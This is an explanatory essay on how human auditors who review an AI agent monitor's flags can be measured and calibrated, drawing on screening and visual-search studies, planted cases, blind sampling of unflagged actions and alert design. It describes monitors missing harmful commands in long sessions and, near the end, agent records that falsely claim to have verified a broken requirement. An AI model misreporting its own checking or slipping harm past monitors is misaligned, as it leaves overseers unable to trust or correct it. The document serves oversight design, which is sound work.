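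*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had more success with bursts of frequent targets. People searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. The researchers scattered ten bursts of 40 bags among these. Half of the bags in each burst contained a target, and people learned after each bag whether they had been right. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. False alarms also rose and d' stayed about the same, so the bursts had made people more willing to report a target rather than better at telling which bags contained one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of Wolfe's manipulations that raised detection of rare targets.

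Bursts also worked on professionals. Chen and Howe report that newly trained airport screeners became more lenient during a burst and stayed more lenient on the ordinary bags that followed. The same happened with cytologists, who look for signs of cervical cancer in cell samples. d' also rose in both groups.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe say it wears off over a few dozen items. However, *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study using images of skin lesions, reports that the effects of prevalence and feedback persist into the next block. If an auditor needed bursts as often as Wolfe's participants had them, the example queue would grow by about 4,000 flags, or 17 days of reading. Auditors would probably also notice when a burst began.

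### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports mix planted cases in with real ones through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the planted threat learns at once that it was a test, and one who misses it gets a message reporting the miss. Screeners also get a message when something they reported was not a test, so that they treat it as a possible real threat. Regulations in many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify weak screeners (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

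Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted a planted-threat system detected more threats than airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and US performance data are classified, so this is only modest evidence that planted threats help people find real ones.

### Which targets the probes help

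Becker and colleagues tested scattered planted cases, which they call probes, in four experiments. In the first, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of them. Some students also got a block of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered through the series, all with a T. The students got feedback only on the extra displays. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by a similar amount, compared with the same students' results without extra displays. Students also took slightly longer to answer "absent", 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

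The second experiment tested whether probes help people find targets that look different from the probes. Another 160 students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes showed each letter.

| Share of probes showing a given letter | Gain in hit rate for that letter (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
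| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

The probes did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared in them. That letter's prevalence had fallen from 10% to 7.5% because the probes made the series longer. Wolfe's group had found something similar with frequent decoys. According to Chen and Howe, a common tool helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun. An organisation that planted only password leaks could therefore expect its auditors to get better at spotting password leaks but not deleted files.

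The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. With probes, the hit rate of 32 people rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not reliably change. Their first dozen or so glances went disproportionately to items resembling the letter that appeared in most of the probes, but they did not examine more items before giving up. An auditor might learn from planted leaks to check the network requests in a record first, which would help only if the harm is in those requests.

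In the fourth experiment, half of the 81 participants got feedback on the probes, and for the other half the probes looked like any other display. The hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4% overall, and feedback did not reliably change the size of the gain. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people overlook about 30% of probes without it, and an unnoticed probe can't change their impression of how common targets are. For the letter that was in only a fifth of the probes, the gain appeared only with feedback.

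They also suggest that probes improve sensitivity, since hits rose and false alarms did not. This is doubtful because false alarms were too rare to measure d'. If a more lenient criterion alone had raised hits from 68.7% to 74.4%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to only about 1.5%, and the study may not have been able to detect such a small change.

Chen and Howe's own experiments used a harder task. Participants looked for faint, fuzzy discs that imitated tumours, and added images that always contained a target raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Hits rose, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d' stayed about the same. Only 13 people searched with the added images, and they were compared with a system in which two people read every image, so the results don't isolate the effect of planting. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial because a false-alarm rate of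 20% would be too high for cancer screening. It might be acceptable for an auditor, since the ideal false-alarm rate in the example queue is 16% with a d' of 2 and a cost ratio of 111.

Participants in that study knew that the researchers had added targets to raise prevalence, and their criterion still shifted. Planting therefore seems to work even when reviewers know about the programme, as long as they don't know which cases are planted.

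### False feedback

An easier way to make people more lenient is to tell them that they miss more targets than they do. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suspected that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms, which leads to a strict criterion when targets are rare. In their experiment, the computer falsely reported a miss on 20% of the displays that had no target. Participants found more of the real targets but also made more false alarms.

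That experiment also gave points for correct answers, so *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) tested false feedback without rewards. People with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, regardless of their actual results. This group missed fewer cancers and made more false alarms than a group that got no feedback, with no significant difference in d'. False praise had no effect on errors. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues tried to reduce both misses and false alarms by telling people that they were worse than average on both. Misses did not reliably fall, and false alarms rose.

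False feedback is a bad tool for an organisation, even though it can shift the criterion in the right direction. An auditor who discovers the deception has reason to doubt all later feedback, including true reports of misses. The message also doesn't depend on the auditor's current criterion, so it would push an auditor who is already lenient enough into needless false alarms. People who got the false criticism also reported less effort and motivation than the others.

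Kunar and colleagues tested two honest alternatives, each with 20 people per group. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in letter searches but not in mammogram searches. Reading a passage about the medical importance of finding cancers reduced misses more than reading a neutral passage did, without a detectable rise in false alarms. This second result needs a larger test because it conflicts with Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, where a warning did not help. Still, describing real incidents to auditors takes little effort.

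Planted cases make it possible to give auditors the same kind of warning truthfully. A message such as "you missed 12 of the last 60 planted cases" pushes them towards leniency, and the effect weakens as they improve.

### 500 planted flags in the example

Suppose an organisation adds 500 planted harmful flags to the 10,089 in the example queue. Now 590 of the 10,589 flags are harmful, so prevalence rises from 0.89% to about 5.6%, and the odds against harm fall from 111 to 1 to about 17 to 1. The organisation should still calculate the target criterion from the real flags alone, because missing a planted flag does no damage.

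An auditor with a d' of 2 who treated planted flags like any others and adjusted fully to the new odds would lower c by ln(111/17)/2, or 0.94. An auditor who made three-quarters of the ideal adjustment for rarity, as people did in the dots experiment by Zheng and colleagues, would lower it by about 0.7. Whether that helps depends on the auditor's starting c. The table counts only real flags and uses a cost ratio of 111.

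| Auditor | c | Harmful flags caught (of 90) | False alarms | Total cost, in units of one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict, nothing planted | 1.0 | 46 | 240 | 5,160 |
| Too strict, 500 planted | 0.3 | 69 | 1,010 | 3,350 |
| Ideal, nothing planted | 0 | 76 | 1,590 | 3,170 |
| Ideal, 500 planted | −0.7 | 86 | 3,840 | 4,280 |

Planting cases removes most of the avoidable loss from an overly strict auditor but increases the loss from a well-adjusted one by about 35%. An organisation should therefore measure an auditor's criterion before trying to change it.

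The prediction is similar if auditors instead try to equalise misses and false alarms, as Schwark and colleagues suggest. With full feedback, an auditor with a d' of 2 would lower c from 1.5 to about 0.9 and catch 48 of the 90 harmful flags rather than 28.

Reading the planted flags adds about 17 hours, or two working days, to the original 42 hours. Writing 500 cases at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, though a team can reuse some of them with other auditors. Following up the extra false alarms takes the most time. For the overly strict auditor, there are about 770 more, which take 48 working days to investigate at half an hour each. In return, the auditor makes 23 more real catches, or one for every 33 extra false alarms. That is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 111, but impossible for a team that can investigate only 500 flags.

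The real shift could be much smaller than 0.7. Planting 500 flags multiplies the odds of harm by more than six, compared with three in Becker's first experiment, but it raises prevalence by only 4.7 percentage points, compared with 15. If people respond to percentage points rather than odds, the slope in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues implies a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Matching the 25% prevalence in Becker's experiment would take about 3,200 planted flags.

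### Measuring an auditor

Planted cases are more certain to be useful for measurement, which doesn't depend on reviewers' criteria moving. Reviewers' hit rate can be estimated from the planted flags and their false-alarm rate from the ordinary ones, because investigations show which confirmed flags were harmless and over 99% of the queue is harmless.

Suppose an auditor catches 48 of 60 planted flags and confirms 500 of the 9,999 harmless flags. Those rates, 80% and 5%, match the opening example, so d' is again 2.49 and c is 0.40. With only 60 planted flags, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 68% to 88%. Across that range, d' rises from 2.1 to 2.8 and c falls from 0.59 to 0.23. Both estimates depend on the same hit rate, so an auditor who catches more planted flags by chance will look both more skilled and more lenient than they are.

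Sixty cases are enough for some decisions. Across that whole interval, the auditor behaves as if a miss were 32 to 58 times as bad as a false alarm, so if the organisation has settled on 111, this auditor is too strict. But detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70% takes many more cases, about 290 planted flags before the change and another 290 after it. Monthly scores for individuals are mostly noise. An auditor with a true hit rate of 80% who sees 20 planted flags a month would fall below a 70% standard about once a year by chance, so a team should pool results over several months or several people before acting on them.

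More ordinary flags would hardly narrow the interval, since there are already thousands. In a separate test with few harmless cases, the number of those cases can be the main limit on precision. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without give a standard error of about 0.25 for d', and that using 400 cases without errors reduces it to 0.16.

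Gan and Gan also recommend testing people with and without the machine's output. Hiding the monitor's score and highlighted step on some planted flags would show how much the auditor relies on that information, and giving a few harmful flags a misleadingly low score would show whether the auditor defers to the score. Repeating the test over the years could reveal whether the auditor is losing skill. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found growths at a lower rate after their hospitals introduced it (22.4%, down from 28.4%), although changes in patients or effort might explain some of the drop.

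Planting flags can slightly change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Sixty planted flags raise the queue's prevalence to about 1.5%, which could lower c by up to 0.2 for this auditor. If the organisation stops planting flags after the test, its auditors may apply a stricter threshold than the results suggested.

### Planted cases that give themselves away

A hit rate on planted flags is only useful if auditors treat them like real ones. Screeners in threat image projection often don't. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of projected images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible artifacts, 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, and 34% had at least one of these faults.

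Recognisable cases inflate the score. If auditors recognise a share r of the planted flags and confirm all of those,

measured hit rate = r + (1 − r) × true hit rate.

With r at 34%, a measured rate of 80% means a true rate of only 70%. Reviewers could recognize planted agent records by a project nobody has heard of, a user who never replies, or a session that ends right after the harmful step. A team could reduce such clues by replaying a real session in a copy of the project and changing one step. It could then show people pairs of harmful records, one planted and one real, and ask which is planted. If they are right much more than half the time, the planted records need to be more realistic.

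Staff also learn to recognize the tests. *Covert Testing*, a page by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), says that once officers consistently detect the testers' methods, the testers start again with harder methods. An auditing team would likewise have to keep replacing its old planted cases.

Realistic planted cases can still be unrepresentative. Cases built from famous incidents will mostly test whether auditors recognise obvious harm. Gan and Gan note that planted errors measure detection only of the types planted, so the set should cover every type of harm the organisation says its auditors can catch, including subtle cases. The team should also run each planted action through the monitor first and queue only those it flags, with the scores it gave them. Otherwise the auditors' hit rate would include actions that would never have reached them.

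The clinic study by Evans and colleagues is a good model for telling staff about planted cases. WBUR (2011) reported that the radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it, and that anyone who detected cancer in a planted scan was immediately told it was planted, so that they didn't try to alert a doctor about a nonexistent patient. An auditor who confirms a planted flag needs to be told just as quickly, or the organisation may stop a working agent unnecessarily.

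These methods are of little use without reliable records. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported their screeners' threat image projection results as the TSA required, partly because the software could not upload them automatically. It also found that the pass rates from one covert testing programme were unreliable. According to HSToday, GAO later recommended that the TSA examine what affects how covert and consistent its tests are, and that it base its choice of test scenarios more on risk.

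### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Checking only the flags can make a bad monitor look excellent. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to mark which of 35,618 job postings offered remote work. The model wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so anyone who checked only the marked postings would have been satisfied. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, mainly those that mentioned remote work once in a long text. Similarly, a monitor could catch agents that announce what they are doing but miss a harmful command in the middle of a long session.

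Reading unflagged actions at random is a weak check for missed harm when harm is very rare. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of the 989,911 unflagged actions, which takes 100 hours, and finds no harm. By the rule of three used earlier for types of flag, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 990 harmful actions. The true number is ten, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 97% of the time. Together with the 90 harmful flags, the sample shows only that the monitor catches at least 8% of harmful actions, when it actually catches 90%. To show that the rate is as low as one in 99,000, an auditor would have to read about 297,000 unflagged actions and find no harm, which would take one person five years.

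A random sample is still a good way to detect a large failure of the monitor. If the monitor had stopped working for some common type of action and let 2,000 harmful ones through, a random sample of 3,000 actions would include about six of them.

Risk-weighted sampling selects more of the unflagged actions that are likely to be harmful. In the two-curve model, raising the example monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds about 40,000 flags, of which 7.5 on average are harmful. The 40,000 highest-scored actions left unflagged at the 1% rate therefore include about three-quarters of the harmful actions missed at that rate.

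| How the team spends 3,000 readings | Missed harmful actions in the sample, on average | Harm that could remain if the team finds none |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all unflagged actions | 0.03 | 990 |
| Only among the 40,000 highest-scored | 0.56 | 40 among those, no limit elsewhere |
| 2,000 among the 40,000, 1,000 among the rest | 0.38 | 60 among the 40,000, 2,850 among the rest |

Weighting by risk makes a discovery up to nineteen times as likely, but it weakens the guarantee for whatever the team reads less often. It also relies on the monitor's scores, which are least useful for the kinds of harm the monitor fails to recognise. A team could choose part of its high-risk sample using other signs, such as whether an action sends data outside the company or whether a user later complained.

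To estimate the total from a weighted sample, the team has to weight each harmful action it finds by the number of actions it represents. With the split in the last row, a harmful action from the top 40,000 counts as 20 and one from the rest counts as 950. A single harmful action found in the low-risk group would therefore dominate the estimate. Farahat had the same problem, since one reading from the largest unmarked group represented as many as 300 postings.

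Farahat also had people read the postings without seeing the salary, the outcome under study, because there were signs that seeing it affected their judgement. Similarly, an audit should hide whether the monitor flagged each action. An ideal auditor who knew that an action was unflagged would require so much evidence to call it harmful that they would miss nearly all of the harm, so a clean result from them would be very weak evidence that there was no harm. Even with a hit rate of 80%, the upper limit on undetected harm rises from 990 to about 1,240. The sample therefore needs its own planted cases to check that the auditors would notice harm.

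For known types of harm, an organisation can measure the monitor with much less work by feeding it planted actions, because no auditor has to read anything. If the monitor flags 270 out of 300, its hit rate on those types is between about 86% and 93%. Gan and Gan suggest repeating this kind of test on new cases from current work, since a fall in the score shows that the work has changed beyond what the checker can handle. The organisation still needs random checks for harm that nobody thought to plant.

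### Adjusting a team's threshold

The procedure below uses the auditor from the measurement example, with 60 planted flags already in the queue.

1. Agree on a written definition of harm and a cost ratio, then calculate the target c from the precision of the real flags. At a ratio of 111, the target is 0.

2. Write planted cases for each type of harm in the definition, at several levels of difficulty. Ask someone who did not write them to confirm from the record alone that each one is harmful.

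3. Tell the auditors that planted cases exist, what the results are for and that confirming one brings an immediate message. Insert them at unpredictable points but at a steady overall rate.

4. After at least 60 planted flags, calculate d' and c with their intervals. Here d' is 2.49 and c is 0.40, with an interval that excludes the target.

5. If d' is too low, improve the records or the training before changing the threshold. If the interval for c includes the target, collect more cases before changing anything.

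6. If c is too high, check that investigators can handle the result of lowering it. At a c of 0, this auditor would catch 80 of the 90 harmful flags instead of 72, and false alarms would rise from 500 to about 1,070.

7. Start with honest information. Give auditors the threshold as a probability, here about one in a hundred, and show them the planted cases they missed. Then measure again.

8. If c is still too high, plant more. The number of harmful flags the queue needs, real and planted together, is roughly the current number × exp(gap × d'/s), where the gap is the distance from c to its target and s is the share of the ideal adjustment for rarity that people make. With 150 harmful flags now, a gap of 0.40 and s at 0.75, the queue needs about 570, which means 480 planted flags instead of 60. The value of s is a guess for auditors, so go up in stages, measure after each one, and plant fewer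 if c falls below the target.

9. Each month, read a blind sample of unflagged actions, most of them high-risk and some random. When a reader finds a missed type of harm, report it to the engineers who maintain the monitor and add similar cases to the planted set.

10. Recalculate the target whenever the monitor's threshold, the agents or the precision of the flags changes. If precision rose to 6.5%, for example, the target for this auditor would fall from 0 to about −0.8, and a c of 0.40 would be much further from it than before.

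## Second reviewers and the presentation of flags

An organisation can also give each flag to a second auditor, or change what an auditor sees next to the record. The effect of a second auditor depends on whether the two auditors make different mistakes and on the rule that combines their verdicts.

### Combining two verdicts

Suppose two auditors each have a d' of 2 and a c of 0, and their errors are independent. Each confirms 84% of harmful flags and 16% of harmless ones. If the organisation investigates whenever either auditor confirms, it misses a harmful flag only when both auditors miss it, so the hit rate rises to 1 − 0.16², or about 97%. But it also investigates a harmless flag unless both auditors dismiss it, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. If the organisation investigates only when both auditors confirm, the hit rate falls to 0.84², or about 71%, and the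 false-alarm rate falls to 0.16², or about 3%.

At a cost ratio of 111, neither rule reduces the total cost of errors in the example queue. Investigating when either auditor confirms prevents 12 misses but adds about 1,340 false alarms, which offset the benefit at this ratio. Requiring both to confirm has the opposite effect. The pair is better than one auditor at telling true flags from false ones, with a joint d' of about 2.5, but the first rule moves the joint criterion to −0.7 and the second moves it to 0.7. The loss from the wrong criterion cancels the gain from better discrimination.

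To benefit, the auditors have to adjust their thresholds to the rule, or the organisation has to combine their opinions differently. The table assumes that the second auditor skips flags the first verdict has already decided, except where the organisation averages two ratings or a third auditor settles disagreements.

| Rule | Each auditor's c | Harmful flags caught (of 90) | False alarms | Extra reading (hours) | Total cost, in units of one false alarm |
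|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 0 | 76 | 1,590 | – | 3,170 |
| Either confirms | 0 | 88 | 2,920 | 281 | 3,170 |
| Both confirm | 0 | 64 | 250 | 55 | 3,170 |
| Either confirms | 0.53 | 81 | 1,220 | 313 | 2,240 |
| Both confirm | −0.53 | 79 | 1,020 | 109 | 2,240 |
| Average of two ratings | – | 83 | 790 | 336 | 1,570 |
| A third auditor settles disagreements | 0 | 84 | 680 | 426 | 1,350 |

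For a small team, the useful arrangement that requires the least reading is a lenient first auditor followed by an equally lenient second one who reads only the flags the first confirmed. It requires a third as much reading as the equivalent "either" rule, under which one auditor's confirmation is enough. Averaging two ratings of how harmful a flag looks works better, because ratings contain more information than yes-or-no verdicts.

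Adding a third auditor gives the best result in this calculation, and British breast screening uses a similar system. However, the English specialists who settled disagreements between an AI and a human reader could hardly tell the AI's true recalls from its false ones, so a third auditor may help much less in practice.

### Shared evidence

All of these gains shrink if the auditors make the same mistakes. For two equally good auditors whose errors have a correlation of r, the earlier formula for combined sensitivity simplifies to

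d'(pair) = d' × √[2/(1 + r)].

Averaging the ratings of two auditors who each have a d' of 2 gives a d' of 2.83 if their errors are independent. If their errors correlate at r = 0.5, the combined d' is 2.31, and the total cost in the example queue is about 2,480 instead of 1,570. In that correlated case, if a false alarm takes half an hour, the second auditor saves the equivalent of about 345 hours, hardly more than the 336 hours they spend reading.

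Two people who read the same record could easily make errors this strongly correlated, for the same reason that an auditor tends to share the monitor's errors. A second auditor is therefore most useful when they have evidence that the first one lacked.

### Knowing that someone else will check

People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) measured effort directly. Participants looked for the letter E among Fs in images that imitated mammograms, and 10% of the images contained an E. The images were blurred except in a small window around the mouse pointer, so Cymek could record how much of each image people examined and for how long.

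In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector in a team. The inspectors did not see each other's results, an arrangement known as blinded checking. Their computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined the results afterwards.

| | Working alone | Team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each image examined | 89% | 98% |
| Time per image | 8.0 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
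| Targets found, of nine in each block | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Team members showed no sign of loafing. The first inspectors found 50% of the targets and the second inspectors found 46%, so teams would have found 73% if the two inspectors' misses were independent. They found 71%, which means the misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. That is plausible for people hurrying through noisy images, where a miss is largely a matter of chance. Auditors who read the same incomplete record would probably share more of their misses.

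In a second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed a colleague had made. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were correct for every target in the first three blocks and absent in the fourth. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and made 0.4 false alarms on average, while first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds and made 3.8. In the fourth block, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine targets, first inspectors found 4.0 and people working alone found 3.2, but these differences could be due to chance.

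Seeing the marks therefore made people work faster and made them more reluctant to add their own, but they were not clearly worse than someone working alone. Teams still found about two-thirds of the targets in that block. The scripted colleague never marked a harmless spot, so the experiment can't show how well a second person corrects false alarms, which are most of what an auditor deals with.

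Loafing may be worse when people have other work to do. Cymek describes an earlier study in which participants checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable colleague's results checked far less, while those who saw no results kept up their effort. In a Dutch breast-screening programme that Cymek cites, blinded double reading found slightly more cancers than nonblinded reading but also produced slightly more false alarms.

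Blinding seems the safer choice for auditors, particularly developers who review flags between other tasks. But a second auditor who receives only confirmed flags knows what the first one decided. An organisation could hide the first auditor's decisions by mixing in an equal number of dismissed flags. With the lenient pair in the table, this would increase the second auditor's reading from 109 to about 218 hours, but it would also reveal some of the harm that the first auditor missed.

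### Before or after the first judgement

The monitor is also, in effect, a first inspector, and an auditor who sees only flagged items knows its verdict on each one. But the review interface can hide the monitor's score, explanation and highlighted step until the auditor has made a provisional judgement.

Kunar found that people examining mammograms missed fewer cancers when the software's marks appeared after they had examined the image than when the marks and the image appeared together (reported in Kunar and Watson, 2023, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*).

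A likely reason is that people stop searching too soon when they see a mark. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, had 163 people look for a T among Ls. One group saw no marks. In displays that contained a T, a red circle surrounded it 75% of the time for a second group and only 25% of the time for a third, and surrounded an L the rest of the time.

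| | No marks | Marks usually right | Marks usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Targets found when the mark was on a wrong letter | – | 42% | 62% |

Nobody told participants how accurate the circles were, yet only those with reliable circles did badly when a circle was wrong. Those participants still found more targets overall, so permanently hiding the step a good monitor highlights would discard useful information. Showing the highlight after a first reading should keep much of the benefit and still make the auditor look at the rest of the session.

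The delay would add 56 hours to the example queue if looking at the monitor's opinion separately takes another 20 seconds per flag. Auditors who have already committed to a verdict may also be slow to change it. But recording their verdicts before and after they see the monitor's opinion would show how often seeing it changes an auditor's verdict and, on planted cases, whether the changes are improvements.

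### Warning auditors about the monitor

A cheaper option is to warn people that the machine makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson tested this in three experiments, each with 40 people without medical training. Half read about the benefits of the software's marks and half about the dangers. The marks were in the right place for 60% of the cancers.

In the first experiment, a mild warning told people that the marks could cause them to miss a cancer if they used the marks incorrectly. The warning made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, one group read a much stronger warning, which described the marks as often incorrect and told people to ignore them, while the other group was told to use them. Half of the images contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers and made fewer false alarms when a mark was in the wrong place, and missed no more cancers than the other group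 when the mark was right.

The third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancers in only 10% of the images. False alarms fell again, but misses did not. People who had read the warning also had a stricter criterion overall.

This is discouraging for auditors, whose main problem is likely to be missed harm. If 99% of flags are false, auditors already see every day that the monitor is often wrong, and telling them so could make them even stricter. The effect of the warning itself is also unclear, because Kunar and Watson compared people told to ignore the marks with people told to use them. Part of the difference could come from the encouragement to use the marks.

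A warning might work better if it were about the monitor's low scores. For example, an organisation could tell auditors that 27 of the 90 harmful flags in the queue have low scores. That would at least shift the auditors' criterion for low-scoring flags in the right direction, although the experiments did not test such a message.

### How the advice is worded

Boxes drawn on an image attract the eye, so Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced them with a written message beside the mammogram. In four experiments with 152 people in total, each person judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

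| Experiment | Message on suspicious images | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Even without boxes, people depended too much on the software. They made more false alarms when it warned of a cancer, and overall they missed more cancers when it gave no warning. They missed the fewest cancers in Experiment 1, where the software used the definite wording and gave no message for the other images. False alarms did not differ reliably between the four versions.

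The benefit of showing no message is easier to apply to auditors than the benefit of definite wording. Only 20 of the 110 "Cancer Present" messages were true. In the example queue, a "Harm present" message on every flag would be false even more often, 99% of the time, and auditors would soon learn to disregard it. A monitor could instead mark its high-scored flags as more suspicious and leave the low-scored ones unlabeled. Labeling the low-scored flags "probably harmless" would be accurate, but it might encourage auditors to stop reading, as the "Cancer Absent" message seems to have done.

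The evidence for both choices is modest. Patterson and Kunar compared separate experiments. None of the participants had medical training, and no group worked without the software.

### Graded alerts

A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how likely harm is, for example by marking each flag "possible" or "probable". An ordinary monitor has two levels, flag and no flag, so a monitor with two grades of flag is a three-level system.

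The two-curve model shows how much the extra levels could help. The example again uses the queue of 10,089 flags and an ideal auditor with a d' of 2, evidence independent of the monitor's and a cost ratio of 111. In its three-level system, the upper grade contains the flags that the monitor would still raise at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That grade holds 70 harmful flags among 1,070, and the lower grade holds 20 among about 9,020. The auditor should use a c of −1.02 for the upper grade and 0.69 for the lower.

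| What the auditor sees | Harmful flags caught (of 90) | False alarms | Total cost, in units of one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels: flag or no flag | 76 | 1,590 | 3,170 |
| Three levels | 81 | 920 | 1,930 |
| Four levels | 81 | 800 | 1,760 |
| The monitor's exact score | 82 | 720 | 1,640 |

The four-level system divides the flags at false-alarm rates of 0.2% and 0.03%. The third level provides about four-fifths of the possible saving, so an organisation has little reason to build an elaborate scale. An auditor who makes only half of the ideal shift between the two grades would still reduce the total cost to about 2,200. The gain depends on the scores accurately estimating the probability of harm.

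Experiments suggest that people get less from this information than they could. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an abstract that appears to describe the same research as Bartlett and McCarley's dots experiment, the aid gave an estimate of its certainty with each verdict, but people still used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. In *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and only 10% of the pairs did not match. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the software's similarity score or only its yes-or-no decision, although their bias shifted.

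The position of likelihood information on the screen may matter. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that this information works best when people perceive it together with the raw evidence, and that a plain yes-or-no cue works better when they can't. For an auditor, this might mean shading the suspicious command according to its score instead of printing a percentage at the top of the page. But shading can also lead the auditor to stop searching too early, so it would be sensible to add it only after a first reading.

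### Ranking instead of deciding

Another approach is to have people pick the item most similar to the target in every display, instead of deciding whether a target is there. Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, reported in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. Under ordinary instructions, people missed many more targets when targets were rare. The researchers could not detect this effect with the similarity instruction.

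The instruction removes two opportunities for error, since people can't give up early by answering "absent" and don't need to decide how much evidence is enough. But a baggage screener eventually has to decide whether to open the bag.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore asked participants to click on the most T-like shape and then say whether it was a true T. People were less willing to say yes when true Ts were rare. The same happened with road videos, where people located the most hazardous place equally well at either prevalence but were less likely to say that a driver would need to respond when hazards were rare. Asking people to pick the most likely place had helped them find it but had not corrected their criterion for saying yes.

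An organisation could use this by having the auditor point to the most harmful-looking step in a session, then rank the session against others. The organisation would itself decide how far down the ranking to investigate. For instance, an auditor could read flags in batches of 20 and choose the most suspicious one in each. The example queue has about 504 such batches, so investigating the chosen flags would use roughly the budget of 500 investigations discussed earlier.

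An auditor with a d' of 2 would catch about 48 of the 90 harmful flags this way. Choosing the best 500 from the whole queue would catch 56, because some batches contain two harmful flags and most contain none. But comparing 20 flags is much easier than ranking 10,000, and 48 is far more than the 8 that an auditor trying to be accurate would catch. If the organisation could investigate more flags, the auditor could choose about three from each batch, which is close to the 16% that the ideal auditor confirms at a cost ratio of 111.

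The investigator still has to give a yes-or-no verdict and may also become too strict. However, about one in ten of the flags that reach the investigator would be harmful, compared with one in 112 in the original queue, and the investigator would have more evidence. Ranking also requires flags that can wait, because an agent that has paused for approval would have to stay paused until 19 other flags arrive.

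The low-prevalence experiments used shapes and videos, so they don't show whether people can compare written records of different tasks as easily. Batches of similar actions would probably be easier to rank than batches that mix unlike ones, such as a deleted folder and an unexpected network request.

### An agent's account of its own checking

An agent's record may include a description of how carefully the agent worked, such as a statement that it checked every requirement. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether a long and confident description makes a reviewer miss errors, using five AI models as the reviewers.

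The models judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, and the analysis covered 4,551 judgements. The customer reviews given to the model always included the evidence of the error. Chen and colleagues varied only the account of the assistant's work, from none to a detailed list of checks. For wrong recommendations, the most detailed account explicitly stated that the assistant had verified the broken requirement.

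On average, the models rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations without an account and 100% with the most elaborate one, so the accounts didn't hide the errors. But the models also rejected more correct recommendations. The false-rejection rate rose most in Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% to 96%. It rose much less in two Claude models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Across all five models, false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity (d') stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while the criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the models had become more inclined to reject recommendations but no worse at distinguishing good ones from bad ones.

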